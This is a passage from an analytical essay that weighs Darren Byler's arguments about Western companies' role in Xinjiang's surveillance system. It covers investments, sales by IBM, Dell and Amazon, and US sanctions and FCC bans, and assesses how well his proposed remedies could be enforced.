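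Princeton told Mac that it had no control over a fund manager's specific decisions. Most limited partners have no such control after signing, but they can negotiate exclusions beforehand. An investor told Mac that some agreements rule out firearms or gambling, but said that none they had seen dealt directly with human rights.

Mac's evidence about Megvii's work in Xinjiang is weak on one point. He repeats a Human Rights Watch finding that the police's IJOP app used Megvii's Face++ software, but a follow-up, Biometric Update's *Investment in Chinese biometrics firms Megvii and SenseTime by U.S. institutions*, treats Megvii as cleared of a briefly alleged role in the surveillance of Muslims, apparently referring to that finding. The evidence about investments doesn't depend on it.

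Some investors put money into SenseTime directly and had more information. The chipmaker Qualcomm joined a $600 million funding round in 2018 and also sold SenseTime processors. In May 2020, more than seven months after the listing, Hawkins found that the investment database PitchBook still named Qualcomm, Fidelity, Silver Lake and the hedge fund Tiger Global as investors. Only Fidelity commented. It recognised "valid concerns" about Xinjiang and said that SenseTime had assured it of strict compliance procedures. American law still allowed such investments, but Fidelity knew about the concerns, and SenseTime's own assurance was weak evidence of compliance.

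A more recent investigation by the consultancy Strategy Risks found that research ties continued after 2019, though mostly with different Chinese partners. It covered two state-backed laboratories, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and Zhejiang Lab, which have published about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. According to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), the Shanghai institute's co-authors included researchers at MIT and Stanford. The institute's director since 2020 came from China Electronics Technology Group, Hikvision's state-owned parent, and the institute works with SenseTime and iFlytek. It acknowledged support from the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once.

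This later evidence gives some support to Byler's account of military funding in joint research, but doesn't confirm his specific claim about the listed companies. The report also documents co-authorship more thoroughly than harm. One of its examples is medical imaging research with Stanford, which it says "can be extended" to identifying and monitoring people on a large scale. This is a possible use, but the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group that paid for the study, doesn't describe police in Xinjiang adopting it.

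### What American companies bought and sold

Amazon bought from Dahua after the listing. In April 2020 Dahua shipped it 1,500 cameras to check workers' temperatures during the pandemic, in a deal worth close to $10 million, according to *Amazon turns to Chinese firm on US blacklist*, a Reuters report published by Fox Business. At least 500 of the systems were for use in the United States. Byler says part of the shipment was for IBM and Chrysler, but the report describes separate orders, for 100 and 10 units.

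The purchase was legal because the Entity List restricts exports to a company, not purchases from it, though the Commerce Department advised caution in any dealings with listed firms. Amazon would not confirm the deal, but said its thermal cameras did not use facial recognition and had no network connection. The main American manufacturer had a backlog of up to several weeks at the time, so Amazon had a practical reason to look elsewhere. But the accusations against Dahua were already public, and Senators Menendez and Rubio wrote to ask Amazon what criteria it used for ending business with companies that violate human rights. The deal was a small and late contribution to the surveillance of Uyghurs, since Dahua had won its Xinjiang contracts years before and one of them alone was worth almost 70 times as much.

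In September 2025, an Associated Press investigation based on leaked emails, government documents, procurement records and more than 100 interviews revealed the sales that most weaken the Detroit comparison. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, reports that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" the country's surveillance system. In August 2009, a month after the Ürümchi riots, IBM cited the riots in a pamphlet promising Chinese officials technology to "ensure urban safety and stability". Having used the unrest to promote its technology, IBM would have a hard time claiming that it never thought about how the technology would be used.

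Kang also connects IBM to the IJOP, though less directly. In 2011 IBM acquired i2, a program that helps police find links between people and events, and it licensed Landasoft, a Shanghai company, to sell the program to Chinese police. Landasoft then developed its own version, which one of its project managers described in a leaked email as "developed based on i2." Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in autumn 2015, and its software powered the IJOP. IBM says that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has no record of i2 sales to Xinjiang's police, and has barred sales to police there since 2015. If that is right, the IJOP's software was modeled on IBM's, but IBM did not supply it.

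Byler's New Mexico slides list hundreds of thousands of internal police files from Landasoft, which he calls "China's Palantir", after the American data-analysis firm. In his column for The China Project, he noted that the system he had analysed ran partly on open-source Oracle products. That alone shows little about Oracle, since anyone can use open-source software without buying it. Kang also cites engineers who said that Xinjiang's systems relied on server and database software from Oracle and Microsoft because of its performance and compatibility.

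Other sales continued after the abuses were widely known. In 2019 Dell hosted an industry summit in Ürümchi and promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" on its official account on WeChat, the Chinese social media platform. Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold cloud software and storage to police in Tibet and Xinjiang, and to organisations there that supplied police with data. Some of these sales were as late as 2022. Until August 2025 the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher marketed DNA kits to Chinese police as suitable for "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans". Dell and Thermo Fisher say they follow export rules. Lawyers told Kang that some of the sales he found might have breached at least the spirit of those rules, but the companies deny this.

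Chips are closer to Check's vans, because the same processor can run a video game or a police database. In a 2020 piece for Brookings, James Millward and Dahlia Peterson warned that Western firms were still selling Chinese companies chips and storage for which China had no good substitute. Mac reports that SenseTime has said it used 14,000 Nvidia chips. But Kang found that Nvidia and Intel had gone beyond selling parts and worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add artificial intelligence to their cameras, until sanctions stopped them.

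Kang's findings support Byler's general argument about American technology better than they support his slogan about Seattle. Much of the evidence that companies sought business from the police concerns IBM and Dell, which are based in New York State and Texas. Microsoft's software appears in Xinjiang's police systems, but the company told Kang it had found no sign of deliberate sales to the police or army for upgrades to the Golden Shield, China's national policing network. Amazon's cloud division said Landasoft had briefly used a small amount of its services, and not for the Xinjiang software.

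Neither Kang's article nor the Human Rights Foundation's release quotes Byler, and he does not appear to have commented publicly on either investigation. Zumretay Arkin, vice-president of the World Uyghur Congress, expressed a view close to his when she responded to Kang's reporting. The Taipei Times reported her as saying that American technology companies and scientific researchers bear responsibility for ethnic repression.

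### The comparison with American surveillance

Byler also thinks American companies do similar work for other governments, including their own. In the New Lines article he cites AnyVision, which received money from Microsoft and tracked Palestinians without their consent, and BI Incorporated, which tracks asylum seekers at the southern US border and uses Google's mapping services. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that Chinese firms describe counterterrorism contracts as a patriotic duty, much as Amazon and Google justify their work for the American military and police.

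Byler makes the comparison most boldly in his New Mexico slides, where he describes deliberate malicious use of surveillance technology as "not significantly different" from its misuse by democratic governments. Yet he also says in the slides that "authoritarian lock-in", in which a regime uses predictive policing to shut down legitimate opposition, requires antidemocratic laws as well as technology. If such laws are necessary, the difference between the two kinds of government is significant, even when a camera does the same thing in both.

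Check rejects the comparison because, he argues, the rule of law, constitutional rights and a strong civil society set the United States apart. The evidence about MegaFace is a good example of the difference. Harvey's list of people who requested the dataset comes from records that Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, obtained under freedom-of-information law. Researchers who want comparable records about Xinjiang's police have had to rely heavily on leaks.

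These protections are weaker for the people Byler has in mind. Asylum seekers can't easily refuse a tracking device, nor can Byler's other "unprotected citizens" easily refuse a face scan. People harmed abroad also have little recourse in American courts. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a suit by members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, who accused Cisco of aiding their persecution with surveillance technology. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), the 6–3 ruling bars courts from creating new kinds of claim under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that activists had used against multinationals, and finds no liability for aiding and abetting under the Torture Victim Protection Act.

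## Does he think sanctions work, and what would he add to them?

Byler supports sanctions on the companies but doesn't expect them to dismantle the surveillance system in Xinjiang. In his 2020 New Lines Institute article, he wrote that the American listings had "introduced a moral and material cost" but had "not been enough to halt the systems". He wanted much wider sanctions, and a worldwide ban on involuntary biometric surveillance that would apply to American as well as Chinese companies.

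### What the American measures forbid

| Measure | Main dates | What it forbids | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing ban | Passed 2018, in force August 2019 | Federal agencies buying Hikvision or Dahua equipment for security uses | State, local and private buyers |
| Entity List | October 2019 (28 bodies, eight of them companies); 2020 (20 more, in May and July); March 2023 (five Hikvision subsidiaries) | Exporting American goods, software or technology to a listed body without a licence | The firm's sales in the United States, and investment in it |
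| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Hikvision from June 2021; SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and others from December 2021 | Americans buying the firm's publicly traded securities | Trade with the firm, and stakes in unlisted companies |
| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | Law from December 2021, enforced from June 2022 | Importing goods made in Xinjiang unless the importer can show no forced labour was involved | Surveillance work itself |
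| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bans | 2022, widened in 2026 | Importing and selling certain Chinese cameras and telecoms equipment | Equipment people already own |

The day after the first listings, SecurityInfoWatch's *Security industry reels from blacklisting of Hikvision, Dahua* (2019) correctly described the Entity List as a limit on exports and treated the federal purchasing ban as a separate measure. The March 2023 additions were aimed more directly at Xinjiang. Wang's *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist* reports that the Commerce Department also confirmed that protecting human rights worldwide was now a criterion for listing. Naming Hikvision's subsidiaries extended the restrictions to them, because at the time a company's listing did not automatically cover its separately incorporated subsidiaries.

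Byler blurs what the Entity List restricts in his New Lines article. He describes Dahua as "banned from buying or selling in the United States", and says the October 2019 listing blocked eight firms from "all trade" with American companies. In a Guardian article the same year he described the restriction correctly. The mistake matters because his first recommendation depends on it. He calls for a "fuller implementation" of the Entity List, meaning an end to American sales of the listed firms' consumer products and prosecution of violators. But selling a Hikvision doorbell in a shop doesn't violate the Entity List, so his proposal would require a new rule.

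The measure closest to his description is a blocking sanction, which freezes a company's American assets and bars Americans from nearly all dealings with it. In March 2023 the two leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked the Treasury to impose one on Hikvision under the Global Magnitsky programme, which targets human rights abusers. The Treasury declined, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Treasury Declined Request to Sanction Hikvision, Lawmakers Say* (2024). The Carnegie Endowment (2022) had already warned that sanctioning Hikvision this way might lead China to freeze the assets of a large American company or move closer to Russia, and would put Washington under pressure to impose the same sanction on Dahua, iFlytek, SenseTime and Megvii.

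The securities ban is narrower than its name suggests. Megvii and Yitu had no publicly traded shares in December 2021, so the ban mainly closed off a future source of money for them. SenseTime, which was about to sell shares in Hong Kong, postponed the sale but went ahead before the end of the month. The ban also did not cover the private funds through which American universities and pension plans had invested. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 goes further and bars Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop artificial intelligence intended for mass surveillance.

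Byler doesn't appear to have commented publicly on either investment measure, and he has said little about sanctions in general since 2022. One of his few later interviews, the March 2024 episode of The Good Robot podcast titled *How China surveils Uyghur Muslims with Darren Byler*, is about technology's role in the persecution of Uyghurs.

### Why he expected the systems to survive

In the New Lines article, Byler gives three reasons for his verdict: the firms had found parts elsewhere, worked through intermediaries, and in many cases still sold consumer products in the United States. He gives no figures for any of these. He was also writing within weeks of the May 2020 listings and about eight months after the first ones. That is very early to judge an export control, since a company can run on stockpiled chips for that long.

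His research on the police gives a better reason. In a 2021 essay for the Wilson Center, *Chinese Infrastructures of Population Management on the New Silk Road*, he analysed a leaked set of about 40,000 police files from Ürümchi. He concluded that the system could not produce the same effects without large numbers of low-level workers, ideological commitment and detention outside the law, none of which American suppliers provide.

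One police file shows how little the outcome might depend on imported parts. In 2018 a police station in the Xiheba neighbourhood reported that the number of people entering the local mosque to pray had fallen by 96.52 percent from the year before. The police credited demolition projects that had pushed many Uyghurs out of the city, the "deextremification" campaign, a checkpoint that checked worshippers' identities, and policies they called beneficial to the people. Only the checkpoint depends much on technology, and a guard with a list of names could do the same job more slowly. The police had reasons to make their campaign look good, so their account of the causes isn't reliable. But if Byler is right about the labour and the detention, even a perfectly enforced export ban would leave most of the system in place.

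He made a similar judgement about forced labour. The 2020 article had urged Congress to pass the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which it did. In July 2022, a month after enforcement began, ChinaFile's *Can a New U.S. Law Prevent Uyghur Forced Labor?* asked several specialists whether the law would work. "Probably not in itself," Byler answered, even if more countries joined in. Chinese companies were already hiding their links to Xinjiang behind shell companies, and some were redirecting goods to Chinese buyers. Others, such as the clothing maker Hongdou, had factories in countries like Cambodia that could keep exporting. He thought only this last tactic gave the United States and its allies new leverage, because they could pressure the host countries.

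Marti Flacks, another contributor to the same ChinaFile discussion, gave a reason why import bans may be less effective in Xinjiang, and it applies to surveillance too. Import bans change what private companies do, and they have worked in cases such as Malaysia, where glove makers paid workers more than $60 million in compensation. But in Xinjiang the government itself runs the labour programme, and the United States is a fairly small market for the region's goods.

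Byler still supported the law, because he thinks its effect on Beijing "ought to be a secondary consideration". He sees its main purpose as ending Americans' own complicity. By that standard, a ban can succeed even if the goods go to someone else. He took the same view of boycotts in his 2021 interview with Franceschini. He supports refusing to deal with Chinese companies involved in the camps and boycotting American companies that support the American police and military. But he calls both a "short-term tactic from a moral justice perspective" that can't change how surveillance works. This position is consistent, but it makes his verdict hard to test, because a sanction's failure to change anything in Xinjiang wouldn't count against it.

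### What happened to the companies

Hikvision has continued to grow. Its revenue rose by 28 percent in 2021, to about 81.4 billion yuan, and reached 92.5 billion yuan in 2025, according to *海康威视前三季度净利同比大增近四成*, a report on a Hangzhou news site (Zheng, 2026). That is an increase of only about 14 percent over four years. Growth picked up in 2026, when revenue for the first nine months rose 12.6 percent to 74.0 billion yuan and net profit rose 38.6 percent to 12.9 billion yuan, according to Hikvision's third-quarter report, *2026年三季度报告* (2026). Newer businesses such as robotics, smart-home devices and car electronics brought in almost a third of revenue in the first half. The company told investors that its main business abroad was growing steadily (National Business Daily, 每日经济新闻, 2026).

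These results support Byler's view that the company could withstand the listings. They don't show that the listings did no harm, since the slow years after 2021 could reflect sanctions, a weak Chinese economy or both. The results are even less informative about Xinjiang, because Hikvision's five police contracts there were together worth about 2 percent of one year's revenue, and losing the whole region would barely affect the company. American investors also have little leverage over it, since three bodies belonging to its state-owned parent hold about 42 percent of the shares, according to the third-quarter report.

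Hikvision and Dahua both disclosed in December 2024 that they had ended their police projects in Xinjiang, which is the strongest evidence that outside pressure achieved something. Hikvision left its Pishan contract about 16 years early, and less than two years after the Commerce Department listed its five local subsidiaries. That timing fits the idea that sanctions made staying less worthwhile.

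Money is at least as plausible an explanation for the companies' exits as sanctions. Government debt had stalled Dahua's largest project before the first listings, and Moyu county was already spending well beyond its revenue. Companies have good reason to leave when a local government can't pay, with or without American pressure. The exits also came seven years after mass internment began, and the end of a contract doesn't mean anyone took the cameras down. Police or another contractor could still be operating them.

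American sales rules have moved much closer to what Byler asked for. The Washington Times (2021) reported that state and local bodies were still buying the equipment, including Modesto, California, which had put Hikvision tablets on its buses to take passengers' temperatures. In late 2022 the FCC banned new models from Hikvision and Dahua, but The China Project's *U.S., U.K., and Australia hit Hikvision, Dahua, and other Chinese tech firms* (2022) noted that the companies could probably keep selling to consumers and small businesses.

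In June 2026 the FCC extended the import ban to older models of equipment used for purposes such as public safety and guarding critical infrastructure, though owners may keep what they have, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). A month later the agency voted to bar other manufacturers' devices that contain key hardware from the listed companies, CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026) reports. That rule took effect on 13 October. The FCC first used it nine days later, against a dashboard camera and a video transmitter with chips from a Huawei subsidiary (Smalley, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, 2026). Hikvision has sued over the FCC's power to withdraw existing approvals, but the appeal judges seemed unpersuaded at an October hearing, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of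 Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

Byler's most concrete demand proved enforceable because electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone can sell them. But the FCC acted to protect American communications networks, not Uyghurs. That weakens the ban as a human rights tool, since Hikvision can't regain its market by leaving Xinjiang.

The advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) argues that export rules have also failed to deal with cloud computing and other digital services. A Chinese firm that rents processing power from an American company can use advanced chips without importing any.

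### Could anyone enforce his other proposals?

Byler also wants the government to use its funding to make universities, research institutes and publishers stop working with listed companies. His model is the campaign against Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded language centres on American campuses. Congress cut off some Defense Department language funding to universities that hosted an institute, and most of them closed theirs. Joint research would be harder to police, because two scientists can write a paper together without a contract between their employers. Publishers would be even harder to influence, because many are based abroad and don't depend on American grants. Byler says all the major technology journals except those of Springer Nature and Wiley appeared to be accepting papers from the listed firms.

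His largest proposal was to extend sanctions far beyond the 17 Xinjiang-related companies he counted on the Entity List in mid-2020. He said "as many as 1,400" technology firms were involved, plus hundreds of manufacturers. He wanted comprehensive sanctions on all products from any company that took part in involuntary surveillance of Muslims in China, restricted their movement or religious practice, identified them by face or voice without consent, or used forced labour controlled by such surveillance systems.

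The list of activities is reasonable, but there isn't enough evidence to apply it to so many firms, some of which may only have bid for work. In his 2021 essay, he asks the government to publish "detailed, unclassified reports" giving the reasons for any sanctions on Chinese technology firms. This is a good safeguard against listing the wrong company, but it would also rule out most of the expansion he had called for a year earlier, unless investigators found far more records than they have so far.

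Byler's essay also makes more modest proposals. He says American companies should not "actively and knowingly" supply firms involved in Xinjiang's surveillance, and those that work with Chinese police should have to disclose their supply chains. A disclosure rule would be practical, since the American government can inspect American companies. It matters because a supplier could otherwise avoid "knowingly" breaking the rule by not asking questions. Byler also wants international bodies to build "democratically-driven" alternatives to Chinese surveillance technology in places such as Hong Kong. That is much less realistic, since the essay also describes how Beijing has gained control over the city's police, media and elections.

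### One rule for Amazon and Dahua

Byler accuses the United States of a double standard for punishing Chinese companies over surveillance while American companies sell tracking tools for use on migrants and other people who can't refuse them. In 2020 he proposed a universal ban on "passive" or involuntary biometric and data surveillance, backed by a new international legal instrument with penalties. In 2021 he called for a global regulator that would act on a "company and country neutral basis". He has also proposed a "cyber court" that would treat Amazon and Dahua alike.

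The charge has become stronger since he made it. American companies earned billions of dollars from the sales to China that the Associated Press uncovered, according to PBS's *How U.S. Tech Created China's Police State* (2025). Washington blacklisted Hikvision but took no comparable action against Dell.

However, a government can reasonably impose heavier penalties for worse abuses, so treating the two countries' firms differently is not always hypocrisy. Byler himself writes in the Wilson Center essay that surveillance harms elsewhere "do not rise to the level of crimes against humanity", as those in Xinjiang do. His argument is stronger as a complaint that the United States has too few rules for its own companies than as a claim that it should punish everyone equally.

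Enforcement is the main weakness of the universal ban. China would have to let an outside body restrain its police, and neither China nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court. Partial bans are possible. The European Union's AI Act has restricted police use of live face recognition in public places since February 2025, but it allows exceptions, including one for preventing a terrorist attack. Officials in Xinjiang treated ordinary religious practice as a sign of terrorism, so a similar exception there would have permitted much of what Byler wants to stop.

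Byler thinks the rules should start from "unprotected citizens". He told Franceschini that for a protected citizen like himself the spread of surveillance is "disconcerting but not dire", while for Uyghurs or undocumented immigrants it is "life defining". Lawmakers who have people like Byler in mind might settle for a consent form or a privacy setting, but consent means nothing to someone who will go to a camp for saying no. Rules written with that person in mind would limit what anyone may collect and for what purpose, which is what Byler asks for. He also wants communities watched by police to have a say in how surveillance is used, and an end to the quotas that push officers to find suspects. He doesn't want to ban all algorithmic tools, and he points out that his own method, ethnography, is a kind of surveillance.

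Byler gives the example of Kuala Lumpur, where auxiliary police wear body cameras with face recognition made by Yitu. Most residents have little to fear from them. But the city also has more than 150,000 refugees, most of them Rohingya from Myanmar, and research by Shae Frydenlund that Byler cites found that such systems make parts of the city off limits to people without papers. Malaysian law doesn't recognise refugee status, so a privacy law that protected only citizens and legal residents would leave out the people the cameras harm most.
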